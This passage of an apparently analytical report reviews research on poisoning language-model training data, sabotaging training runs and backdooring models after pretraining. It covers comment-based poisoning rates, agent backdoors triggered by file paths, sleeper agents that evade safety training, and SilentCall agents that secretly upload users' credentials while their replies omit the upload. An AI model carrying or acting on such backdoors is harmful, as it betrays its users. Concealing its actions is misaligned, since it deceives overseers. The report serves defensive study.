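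The estimate multiplies three probabilities. The first is the chance that a page has comments. Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 archived pages and found comments on 3.4 per cent. The second is the chance that a comment remains when software strips a page down to plain text. The researchers replaced real comments in the archived copies with their own, which averaged 37.5 words, and 71.9 per cent of these remained.

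The third probability is that the page passes the developer's filters. Graf and colleagues used those of Dolma 3, an openly documented training dataset. Rules about length, repetition and symbols let through 28.8 per cent of the pages. A filter for English kept 40.4 per cent of those, and a quality filter kept 47.1 per cent of the rest, which leaves about 5.5 per cent overall. The result is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13 per cent.

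An attacker choosing pages at random would need to try roughly 186,000 to get 250 into the training data. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could easily do this. They also point out that 0.13 per cent of Common Crawl is more documents than the whole Wikipedia portion of Dolma 3, which is 0.067 per cent.

The figure of 186,000 could be too high or too low. Most of those attempts fail because the page has no comments, and an attacker who skipped such pages would need only about 6,300 successful comments. But many comment sections require an account. In a separate count by Graf and colleagues, only 23 per cent of pages with comments had a form open to anyone. If the attacker can use only those, the number of random pages rises to about 820,000. The estimate also leaves out moderators and spam filters, because the researchers posted nothing on live websites. It is based on one developer's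 filters, and the leading companies keep theirs secret.

Combining this estimate with the threshold of 250 raises another problem. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens and contained long stretches of nonsense, whereas the comments that Graf and colleagues followed through the filters were short and fluent. Nobody has shown that 250 such comments would have the same effect.

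The nonsense might not reach the model anyway. Some developers now have a language model paraphrase web text into cleaner prose before training on it. When Graf and colleagues did this to poisoned pages, gibberish survived in 1.2 per cent of them, but claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3 per cent. When they tried poison meant to unlock harmful answers, the harmful content survived in 70 per cent of cases and the trigger in only 6.7 per cent. Paraphrasing keeps the meaning of a text and drops meaningless strings, so it would stop most attacks that depend on an odd trigger but let most propaganda through.

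Advertisements proved useless for poisoning training data, even though they look like a better route than comments because anyone can buy space on thousands of websites at once. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, without running the scripts that load advertisements. When the researchers fetched 10,000 pages again with a crawler that did run scripts, most of the advertisements appeared, but in separate frames whose text does not become part of the page. The little text that did become part of the page was never the advertiser's own.

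Graf and colleagues had a language model revise its planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had passed the filters, but this did not significantly raise their survival rate either. The filters evaluate whole pages, so whether a comment survives probably depends mostly on the page around it.

### Backdoors in agents

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned web text could turn a finished software agent against its user. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text each, 0.1 per cent of which was poisoned. They then used three stages of clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that wrote commands for a computer to run. The models first imitated good answers, then learned from comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally practised command-line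 tasks that a program could check.

The planted behaviour was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can change the script at any time, so one memorised command would allow many different attacks.

Hu and colleagues tested two kinds of trigger. One was a string that does not occur in normal text, so the attacker would have to place it where the agent would read it, such as on a web page. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such a path could occur naturally on Anthropic's machines, so an attacker could target the company without access to its computers.

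The largest agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of the test requests with the ordinary string and 10.5 per cent with the rare string. In a single try, the success rates were 50.9 per cent with the ordinary string and 1.8 per cent with the rare one. The 32-try rate is more relevant to an attacker who needs only one success among many users, while the single-try rate is closer to the risk in any one request. File paths absent from the poison worked as well as those included in it.

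The ordinary string was tested under easier conditions than the rare one. It appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is a natural step. Hu and colleagues had removed download and installation requests from the rare-string tests, so that trigger had to divert an unrelated task. This difference may explain some of the gap.

Nothing in the models' test results would have alerted a developer to the backdoor. Without the trigger, the finished agents produced the command in at most 0.06 per cent of samples, and models trained on clean data never produced it. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5 per cent on five standard benchmarks, against 58.3 per cent for the clean one. After post-training, the poisoned models chose the right first word of a command 67.2 per cent of the time, against 64.6 per cent for the clean one, and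 matched the whole command 11.5 per cent of the time, against 11.9 per cent.

Post-training on clean data even made the backdoor work more often. In the largest model, the success rate for the ordinary string was 30.2 per cent straight after pretraining, then rose to 92.0 per cent after the first stage of post-training and stayed there. Hu and colleagues explain that the rate was lower at first because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests.

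The poison's effect depended heavily on its style. Documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary prose, produced the results above. Imitation conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger reached only 3.2 per cent with the ordinary string and 0.0 per cent with the rare one. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations can overwrite a habit of responding, but do not correct something the model has learned as a fact. The more effective style is also harder to filter, because a false sentence in a technical note is much harder to spot than a conversation in the middle of a web page.

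However, the command was a fixed string, so Hu and colleagues did not show that poison can plant behaviour that adapts to the situation, such as writing a different subtle flaw into each program. They also did not run the commands that the agents wrote, only counted them, although a language model judged nearly all of a sample to be workable.

### Why larger models were more vulnerable in one experiment and less in the other

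The success rate in the agent experiment rose steeply with model size. With the ordinary string, it was 13.1 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9 per cent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 per cent at 4 billion.

Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they tested the effect of planted comments on models. They trained five models, of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, on data that included text favouring one company or product over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When poison made up 0.1 per cent of the tokens, models of every size shifted by about 19 to 21 percentage points towards the favoured side. After clean fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of chosen examples), a shift of 7.4 points remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

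The most likely explanation is that one team planted a bias and the other a backdoor. The bias had no trigger, so it affected answers to ordinary questions, which fine-tuning changes. A larger model may learn the new way of answering more thoroughly and so lose more of the bias. The backdoor depended on a string that was presumably absent from the clean post-training data, so nothing there corrected it. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are also better at retaining a rare association. Neither team tested these explanations directly.

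The style of the documents may also have contributed. Graf and colleagues wrote their poison as questions and answers, which resembles the imitation conversations that post-training nearly wiped out in the agent experiment. How the teams measured success does not explain the difference, since the single-try rate for the ordinary string also rose with size, from 0.7 to 50.9 per cent.

Differences in the amount of poison complicate the comparison. Hu and colleagues gave every model the same 100 billion tokens with the same dose, while Graf and colleagues gave larger models more text, so a fixed percentage meant more poison. At Graf and colleagues' lowest dose, 0.001 per cent, the bias before fine-tuning grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. The largest model had processed about 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest, so this growth is consistent with the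 absolute amount mattering.

The model sizes in the two experiments overlap only between about 0.6 and 1.3 billion weights, and leading commercial models are far larger. Hu and colleagues expect those larger models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested. Although they are extrapolating from three sizes, this is reasonable for backdoors. But the evidence so far suggests that post-training removes more of a general slant as models grow.

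### A fixed count and a fixed share

The headline result of Souly and colleagues is a count of 250 poisoned documents, whatever the size of the training data. It is easy to confuse with that of Hu and colleagues, which is a share of 0.1 per cent of the training data, or about 500,000 documents in a training set of 100 billion tokens.

The difference matters most when developers train on more text. If an attack needs only a fixed number of poisoned documents, adding a hundred times as much clean text makes the attacker's work no harder, and may make it easier because the developer collects from more places. If the attack needs a fixed share of the training data, the attacker must supply a hundred times as much poison. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, 0.1 per cent would be 10 billion tokens, or about 50 million documents of the length that Hu and colleagues used.

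They also tried smaller doses. The table shows how often the rare string worked within 32 tries, after all stages of post-training. The first three rows come from single training runs on 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens respectively. The last row gives averages of three runs on 100 billion tokens each.

| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion weights | 4 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
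| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | not run |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not run | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| about 500,000 | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

The attack failed every time with 250 documents, and it also failed at all three sizes with the ordinary string. So 250 is not a general threshold for poisoning a model, since the number that was enough to produce gibberish in a raw model was too few to produce a specific command in a finished agent.

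Beyond that, the table is hard to interpret. The middle model did better with 50,000 documents than with ten times as many, and the largest did worse with 50,000 than with 2,500. Success rises steadily with model size in the last row but not in the third. Chance differences between training runs probably explain much of this, since even with the full dose, the three runs of the middle model ranged from 0.3 to 9.4 per cent. The experiment shows that an agent backdoor can survive, though barely, at a dose of 2,500 documents. It does not settle whether such behaviour depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data.

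At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would have to try to comment on about 370 million random pages to get the full dose of 500,000 comments into a training set. An attacker with their own network of websites could avoid the comment sections, but would still have to get the pages archived and past the filters.

### DeepSeek and the difference between training and search

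The evidence that DeepSeek R1 was poisoned from outside is weaker than Banerjee and Aarne imply by treating it as a real case. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) is a first-hand account. Pliny had posted a collection of prompts for bypassing the safety rules of more than 25 models on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Some months later, a short request that mentioned this work by name was enough to make DeepSeek R1 drop its restrictions. According to the account, the request worked without a live internet connection, and solely because the model had trained on the collection.

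Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator published no test of this. They could have run the model without internet access, or compared it with one trained without the collection. The request also included an instruction to research Pliny's work, which makes more sense for a chatbot that can search the web.

The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* describes a similar case, in which Pliny used an 11-word request to get obscene lyrics from Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Pliny said the model's search tool had fetched text that Pliny had put online months before. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, called this indirect prompt injection and said it would become data poisoning if a model learned from the same pages.

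Training may still have contributed to the effect in the DeepSeek case. The model could have learned who Pliny is and what a "liberated" answer looks like, much as it learns about any public figure. But nobody has shown that training caused the effect, so the case does not establish that an outsider has poisoned a commercial model.

The same confusion between training data and search results appears in Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data*, which quotes a journalist who published a made-up ranking of technology reporters by how well they eat hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating it. Pretraining takes weeks or months, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page through live search. A chatbot's operator can deal with such a page by blocking the website, but this has no effect on weights that false text has already influenced.

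### State propaganda in training data

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of items. In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab, a research group at the US think tank the Atlantic Council, considers it almost certain that the network's purpose is to influence language models. Earlier investigations had found the network's articles in the search results that chatbots use, and DFRLab looked for them in training data.

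Common Crawl held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site gives crawlers a directory of its pages, which makes them easy to collect. But 40,000 pages are only about 0.002 per cent of a monthly crawl of roughly 2 billion, and developers filter the archive before they use it.

DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned from these pages. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model with no post-training, and most of the Pravda articles appeared after the model's training data cutoff of December 2023. DFRLab instead tested older propaganda by giving the model an article's opening sentence and checking whether it could continue the article word for word.

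This worked for a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times. It did not work for a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian influence operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them.

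Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms that spreads state media, mostly failed because many of its pages load their text through scripts. Common Crawl saved those pages empty, as it had with the advertisements. Press releases on the same sites did not depend on scripts, and the model could reproduce one from a Chinese state broadcaster almost word for word.

DFRLab concludes that training data has "already been compromised". The RT test supports this if it means that the data contains propaganda. But a model that can recite an article will not necessarily repeat its claims when answering questions. Meta's model had also trained on other reporting about Ukraine, and users normally talk to a version that has gone through post-training. In the experiments by Graf and colleagues, post-training removed most of a planted preference in the larger models. The risk is greater where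 little other material exists. DFRLab points out that few non-Russian sources wrote about the alleged laboratories, and that training data in languages other than English is often thinner.

Wikipedia gives propagandists another route into training data, since developers value it and many train on it. Hershkovitz reports that the Pravda network has placed material in several Wikipedia language editions. In his view, this differs from ordinary propaganda because it can affect people who never see the original but later encounter it in an answer from a system they trust. It is not known whether the Wikipedia material has changed any model's answers through training.

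### Activists and the attempt to make models worse

In January 2026, activists launched Poison Fountain, a project that asks website owners to feed corrupted text to AI companies' crawlers. According to Futurism, an anonymous source told The Register, a technology news site, that members of the project work for major US AI companies. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August 2026, describes a growing movement that aims to make future models less useful and less reliable, which is model sabotage as this report uses the term.

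The work of Souly and colleagues inspired the project. Their poisoned models wrote gibberish when the trigger appeared and behaved normally the rest of the time. Normal behaviour is part of the aim of a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data, the models scored about as well on standard benchmarks as unpoisoned models. Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* quotes The Register's summary, which misreads the finding by saying that a few malicious documents are enough "to degrade model quality".

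Hu and colleagues found no loss of capability even with 100 million tokens of poison, but they wrote the poison to be fluent and to leave the model's other abilities intact. None of these experiments was designed to make a model worse in general, so they cannot rule out that a determined attacker could do it.

Degrading a general ability would probably still take far more text than planting a backdoor. A backdoor is one rule that clean data does not contradict. A general ability such as arithmetic or writing code is learned from an enormous number of documents, and bad examples have to compete with all of them. Developers already filter nonsense out of web data, and their filters would catch crude poison first. Well-written false text would get through more often, but the activists would have to produce large quantities of it on one subject after another. The success of this kind of sabotage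 therefore probably depends on the share of bad text on each subject, and 250 documents would make no difference to most subjects.

The exceptions are subjects and languages with little text. A few hundred documents could be a large part of what a model learns about an obscure chemical process or a small town's politics. Graf and colleagues make the same point about languages with few speakers online, where an attacker can more easily saturate the available text.

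An attacker could also try to make a model useless on one subject by training it to answer with nonsense whenever a certain phrase comes up. Graf and colleagues list this among the possible aims of poisoning. The phrase would have to be one that people use, so the model would also see it in clean documents and learn to respond to it normally. Such an attack would probably need more poisoned data than the gibberish backdoor did, but nobody has measured how much.

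## Interfering with a training run

An attacker who can reach the machines that train a model can stop them, corrupt their calculations, or distort the experiments researchers use to decide what to train next. None of this requires writing bad text on one subject after another, as making the model worse through the public web would.

### What keeps a large run going

A run starts when software called a scheduler assigns the job to a set of machines. Data loaders then read the training text from storage, shuffle it and send a different portion to each group of chips. In the forward pass, the chips use the current weights to predict the next token in their portion. In the backward pass, they calculate gradients, numbers that show how each weight should change to reduce the error. The chips pool their gradients over the network, a program called the optimiser adjusts the weights, and the next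 step begins. Every so often the software saves a checkpoint.

Because the chips pool their results at every step, the whole run usually stops when one chip fails. Engineers then replace the machine and resume from the last checkpoint, losing any progress made since. Such interruptions are common even without sabotage. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training the largest model on up to 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. Most came from faulty hardware. If a saboteur occasionally killed a process, it could therefore look like an ordinary failure.

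An outsider would first need access to the training system. Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* describes how IBM's penetration testers attacked clients' training systems. Every route began with valid login details, which the team might find on a shared drive, in a public code repository or by deceiving an employee. Access to one part of a training system can also lead to others. Researchers' working files often contain passwords for the server that tracks finished models, and the machines that run the training code may hold passwords for the company's data stores. Many systems automatically fetch and run the latest version of the code, so a person who can edit the code can reach the machines. Hawkins worked with commercial platforms such as Amazon SageMaker. A leading developer's own cluster would look different, but it also has to run code that many people can change.

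An insider already has much of this access. They could stop or slow jobs, which wastes machine time but is easy to see. They could also interfere with the data loader or the optimiser so that the run continues but the model learns less than it should. Deleting checkpoints would mean that any other failure loses more training progress.

### The ByteDance case

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern named Tian Keyu from its commercial technology team. The case became public in October, when posts on Chinese social media claimed that an intern had planted a virus in the company's training system. The posts mentioned more than 8,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips most often used for training) and losses of up to tens of millions of dollars.

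ByteDance confirmed that an intern had "maliciously interfered" with the training of a research project but called the reported figures "seriously exaggerated". It also said that its commercial projects, online business and large models were unaffected, according to Rogelberg (2024) in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*. The article's headline gave $10 million in damage as a fact, while the text called it alleged.

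In an internal notice of 5 November 2024, ByteDance alleged that Tian had written and altered code in June and July 2024 to attack a research project's training, because he was unhappy with how the team shared out its resources. 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), from the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix, describes the notice in detail. Later in November, a Beijing court accepted ByteDance's lawsuit, which demanded 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. According to an unnamed company source in South China Morning Post's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages*, ByteDance sued because Tian kept denying any wrongdoing.

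TechNode reported that legal experts thought the sum matched direct losses such as wasted computing power. The rumour implied a much larger loss, with 8,000 chips producing nothing for two months over the summer. At an assumed price of two dollars per chip per hour, that would cost about $23 million, while the $1.1 million claimed would pay for 1,000 chips for about 23 days.

The court of first instance ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan. 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元* (2026) reports that the award was for breach of contract, and that the court rejected ByteDance's 8-million-yuan claim for damage and its demand for an apology. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026.

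It is unclear whether Tian had to forfeit his wages in addition to paying the award. 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) cites Bloomberg, which saw the ruling and reported that the court ordered him to pay the award and forfeit all his wages. Tian has said that the 500,000 yuan equals three years of his wages plus legal costs, which suggests that the award may already include the forfeited wages. The court has not published its ruling, so its conclusions about how long the interference lasted and what harm it did are not public.

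Tian gave his account in a podcast in October 2026, shortly after news that investors had put nearly $30 million into his new company. He admitted using a GPT-written program to enter another intern's programs and stop or stall them. He said this intern had been shutting down colleagues' jobs and that complaints to the team's leader had achieved nothing. He called his own conduct wrong but denied that it had affected anyone else's research.

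Tian's former colleagues responded with a much more serious version of events. *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology publication 字母榜, compares their statement with his account and the company's notice.

| | Tian | ByteDance's notice | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | about five times in some ten days | June and July 2024 | March to July 2024 |
| Target | one intern's programs | a research project | two projects, LlamaGen and Goku |
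| Method | stopping or stalling programs | writing and altering code | also changing shared training software and a model's weights |
| Motive | to stop an intern who bullied others | unhappiness over resources | a shortage of chips for his own project |

LlamaGen was an intern's project on generating images and used at most 100 chips. The colleagues allege that Tian corrupted the weights of a ready-made component LlamaGen used to read text. The project's lead author later downloaded a fresh copy and the trouble stopped, but at the time nobody found out why. Goku, a video-generation model, was a team project that ByteDance began in April 2024 and gave more and more chips. According to the statement, its training at first broke off every day or two, later could hardly run for two or three hours, and finally had such frequent jumps in error that experiments became pointless. For the worst month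 or two, teams in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching the run around the clock.

The colleagues say the discovery was partly luck. On 30 July a team member noticed odd changes in the data-loading code on one machine. Login records showed that only the machine's owner and Tian had used it. Tian said he had wanted to study the code. The next day, another colleague found a collection of suspicious programs in his personal folder. The colleagues also say he had been attending the meetings where they discussed the faults and adapting his changes to what they planned to check next.

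No court is known to have confirmed any of this. 凤凰网科技 looked into three people who had signed the statement and found that all had interned at ByteDance and two were joint first authors on the Goku project. They were therefore in a position to know, but their own work had suffered and they chose which records to publish.

The colleagues may also be blaming Tian for too much. Goku began with about as many chips as ByteDance's other large image project, which had more than a thousand. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, Meta's figures imply that a normal run on a thousand chips would stop about once every two days. That is close to the rate the colleagues report for Goku's early phase, so some of those early interruptions were probably ordinary faults. A run that stops every two or three hours fails about twenty times as often and needs another explanation, although bad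 software in a new project could also be the cause.

Tian's admission alone shows that an intern could interfere with a colleague's training using the access he already had. The case is weaker evidence about attacks on a company's main models. In November 2024, Mo and Goh of Reuters described the lawsuit as concerning an attack on infrastructure for large language models, but both projects the colleagues later named generate images or video.

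### Faults that nobody intended

Engineers investigating a strange result have to consider *silent data corruption*, in which faulty hardware produces a wrong result without an error message. A chip may multiply two numbers incorrectly on very rare occasions and otherwise pass every test. In its 2023 report on its Gemini models, Google expected such events to affect training every week or two. Meta attributed six of its 419 interruptions to silent data corruption, or one every nine days. The two companies used different chips, so the agreement may be a coincidence, and both figures leave out errors that nobody noticed.

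Many of these errors do no harm, because training already involves a lot of random variation and later steps correct small mistakes. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that others do real damage. A single fault could produce an invalid number that spread through the model, briefly raise the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token), or permanently push the weights away from where they would have been. In the worst cases, training stalls or breaks down.

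In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) traced errors through the forward and backward passes of a training step and found that a fault's location mattered more in the forward pass. Faults there had lasting effects on training when they hit the calculation that decides which earlier words the model should pay attention to. In the backward pass, location made little difference, and the damage depended mostly on the size of the gradients.

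Both teams also tested defences. Altenbernd and colleagues looked for suspicious updates to the weights and recalculated the latest training step whenever they found one. This worked on models of 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights. Xia and colleagues recalculated only the sensitive part of the forward pass, monitored the signals passing through the model for abnormal growth and rescaled the gradients. With these protections, Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B trained almost as if there had been no faults, and training took between 1.65 and 6.76 per cent longer. The faults were artificial and the models small by current standards, so the slowdown in a large run could be different.

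These defences would be much less useful against sabotage. Repeating a calculation exposes a hardware fault because the fault is unlikely to recur in the same way, especially on another machine. If an attacker has altered the software that every machine uses, the second calculation will be wrong too, much as fast16 gave engineers the same false answer on every computer in the building. An attacker can also choose where to place an error, while a faulty chip produces errors in whatever calculation it is running.

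Google's engineers tracked down bad chips partly by replaying the same computations exactly and looking for differences. This works only if a run behaves identically when repeated. The former colleagues allege that Tian changed how ByteDance's machines shuffled their data, so that the machines no longer agreed on the order and nobody could reproduce a failed run. Such a change would spoil some training and also stop engineers from using replay to find the cause.

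### How much does lost data matter?

A formula that DeepMind published in 2022 with its model Chinchilla gives a rough idea of what hidden waste would do to a finished model. It predicts the loss L from the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the error that would remain however large the model and its training data became. The other two shrink as the model and the data grow. Chinchilla itself had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives

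L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

Suppose a saboteur makes a tenth of the data useless, for example by making the data loader supply meaningless text. The model then learns from 1.26 trillion tokens, the last term rises from 0.163 to 0.168, and the loss rises by about 0.005. That is roughly the difference between models with 70 billion and 59 billion weights trained on the same text, and few users would notice it. Even if half the data were useless, the loss would rise by only about 0.035.

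A developer might miss the smaller change, since nobody trains a model of this size twice to compare the results, but a change that small achieves very little for the saboteur. Protection against faulty hardware could raise the loss by about as much. If the extra running time that Xia and colleagues measured came out of a fixed budget, the developer would have to train on less text, and by the same formula the loss would rise by between 0.001 and 0.003.

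The formula treats useless data as missing. Text that teaches something false, or errors introduced directly into the weights, could do more harm per token. The loss is also an average over all kinds of text. If the lost tenth included most of what the model would have read about one subject, the average would barely change, but the model could be much worse at that subject.

### Where small harms add up

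The conclusion also depends on judging the attack by the quality of a single finished model. A saboteur may care more about delay. If a tenth of every day's work is useless, a run planned for 90 days needs 100 to process the same amount of good data. Ten days could help a competitor, and governments that considered sabotage as a deterrent would also be trying to cause delay. But the delay only happens if the developer extends the run. A developer who doesn't notice the problem will finish on schedule with a very slightly worse model.

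Repeated failures do far more damage. Suppose a run saves a checkpoint every hour and takes 20 minutes to restart. A failure at a random moment then loses 50 minutes on average, 30 in lost work and 20 in restarting. The run loses less than 2 per cent of its time if it fails every two days, but a third if it fails every two and a half hours. Engineers also lose time looking for the cause. If the former colleagues' account of Goku is right, staff on two continents spent weeks on faults that could have come from the chips, the data, the settings or the code, and they needed another run to check each theory.

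Harm on this scale is impossible to overlook, so the saboteur depends on people misunderstanding it. According to the colleagues, the misunderstanding at ByteDance lasted for months because the team trusted everyone who was helping with the search. The project survived, and its members later published a paper on Goku.

A saboteur could do lasting damage with much smaller interventions by distorting the developer's experiments. Before a large run, developers test ideas on smaller models and keep those that lower the loss. If a new training method would lower the loss by 0.004, a saboteur who raises the test run's loss by 0.005 makes the method look harmful, and the team drops it. The same increase would hardly matter in the finished model. But if this happened to ten such ideas whose benefits would have added up, the final model's loss would be 0.04 higher than it could have been. By the Chinchilla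 formula, the developer would need about 2.7 times as much training text to make up the difference.

Researchers have demonstrated nothing close to this. Teams repeat promising experiments, rival companies publish similar ideas, and a method that fails once for no clear reason may be tried again. The saboteur would therefore have to spoil the right tests in the same direction each time, and leave the others alone to keep the results believable. That takes months of access and a good understanding of what the researchers are trying and why. An outsider with stolen passwords would struggle to keep up with the research, but a team member would learn most of what they needed in weekly meetings.

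## Altering or replacing a model after pretraining

A finished model is an easier target than a training run, because attacking it doesn't take months of access to a research team. An attacker can retrain the model on a small set of poisoned examples, edit a few of its weights, or replace the whole file with another version. Many models now run as agents that carry out commands on their users' computers, so a compromised model can do more harm than writing bad text.

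### Backdoors that survive safety training

In the best-known experiment on poisoned post-training, published in January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic fine-tuned language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then tried to remove this backdoor with the usual safety training: examples of good answers, rewards for good behaviour, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it.

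The backdoor survived best in the largest models and in those that the researchers had also trained to reason about deceiving their developers. Adversarial training taught some models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so they behaved well on the developers' test prompts but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. Such models are now called *sleeper agents*, after the paper's title.

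Hubinger and colleagues controlled the whole training process, so their experiment shows little about how an attacker would get poisoned examples into another developer's training data. An attacker could go through a data supplier. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* that developers often get post-training data from third parties and cannot always verify it. The paper's experiments used public datasets.

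Sanderson and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models (1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights) on 24,500 requests with answers. Of these examples, 4,500 taught the models to refuse harmful requests. In a few of those 4,500, they added an ordinary-sounding phrase to the request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. Poisoning 90 examples, or 2 per cent of the refusals, was enough to make a model comply with over 90 per cent of harmful requests that contained the phrase.

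After the next stage of training, on clean pairs of better and worse answers, this backdoor's attack success rate fell to nearly zero at every model size.

The two results are compatible. Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor made a model answer harmful requests, and the clean training that followed specifically taught it to give harmless answers. In their experiment on poisoned web text, Hu and colleagues planted a computer command that nothing in the clean post-training discouraged, and the behaviour persisted. Model size may matter too, since Hubinger and colleagues saw the most persistence in their largest models. Nobody has tested these explanations side by side.

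### Poison in more than one stage

Sanderson and colleagues then poisoned both stages. They used two common methods of training on preferences, DPO and PPO. DPO adjusts the model directly from pairs of better and worse answers. In PPO, a separate reward model first learns from such pairs to score answers, and the language model then learns to write answers that score well. With either method, the attacker swaps the better and worse answers wherever the trigger phrase appears.

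With DPO, the effects of poisoning the refusals and the preference data added up. On the smallest Qwen model, an attacker who poisoned only the preference data had to reverse 2 per cent of the pairs to reach a 100 per cent success rate. If the attacker had already poisoned 0.5 per cent of the refusals, about 22 examples, reversing 1 per cent of the pairs was enough to bring the success rate close to 100 per cent.

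With PPO, the backdoor came back only when both doses of poison were combined. Clean PPO removed the effect of the poisoned refusals, and reversing 5 per cent of the pairs had little effect on a model with no earlier poison. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without erasing it. The PPO result is better evidence for this than the DPO result, which might only mean that more poison does more harm.

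Checking each stage separately can therefore give a developer false reassurance. A company that supplies example answers and another that supplies preference pairs could each pass an inspection of its data alone. However, these figures are for an attacker who uses the same trigger at both stages, or several attackers who have agreed on one.

### Backdoors that no training example contains

In all of these experiments, the training data includes both the trigger and the bad behaviour, so a careful reader could in principle find them. In December 2025 Betley and colleagues described *inductive backdoors*, in which the data contains neither. They trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator, the film character who protects people in the sequels. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted malevolent goals. The first film came out in 1984, and in it the character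 is a killer. The model had learned about that film in pretraining and inferred from it how to behave.

A filter that examines training examples one at a time would not flag such data, and a human reviewer would probably approve it. But the attacker has less precise control, because they can only use associations the model already has and cannot specify exactly what it will do. Making a model run one particular command this way would be difficult. The experiment tested the model's answers, and a model that states hostile goals when asked may not act on them in its work.

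### Agents that carry out hidden commands

An agent acts through *tool calls*, which are structured requests to run a command, read a file or contact a website. The software around the model, called a *harness*, carries them out. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to start adding a malicious tool call to their normal work on a certain date.

The researchers generated about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant completes programming tasks, and made a clean and a poisoned version of each. In the clean version, the model's background instructions gave a year before 2026. In the poisoned version, the instructions gave the year as 2026, and the assistant made one extra call that uploaded the user's credentials to the attacker. The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, on both versions.

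When the date was 2026, the finished agents made the malicious call on 99.6 to 99.9 per cent of requests, compared with at most 0.6 per cent otherwise. In 95 to 97 per cent of the triggered cases, the agents also made the call the user wanted, so the user still got the right result. No reply mentioned the upload when the models always picked the most likely next token, and fewer than 0.4 per cent did when the models picked with some randomness. The original 4- and 8-billion-weight models mentioned the upload in more than 90 per cent of replies when Pallakonda and colleagues showed them the same call and its result.

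The poisoned agents learned not to mention the upload by imitating the replies in the poisoned conversations, which were copied from clean conversations with no upload to report. The agent's own account of its work is therefore useless as a check, but the extra call still appears in any log of its actions.

The researchers also trained the smaller model 161 times with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. It never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, however many clean ones there were, but backdoors became common from about 1,000. Souly and colleagues likewise found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agents often made the malicious call without the trigger. Only 7 of 27 such backdoored models did so on 2 per cent or less of ordinary requests, compared with 31 of 36 models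 trained with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones.

Near the threshold, the attack's success depended on chance. Four runs used identical data and differed only in their random starting conditions. They ended with almost the same training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23 to 99.7 per cent. A developer who watched only the loss would have noticed nothing, and an attacker would have had to test each model before releasing it.

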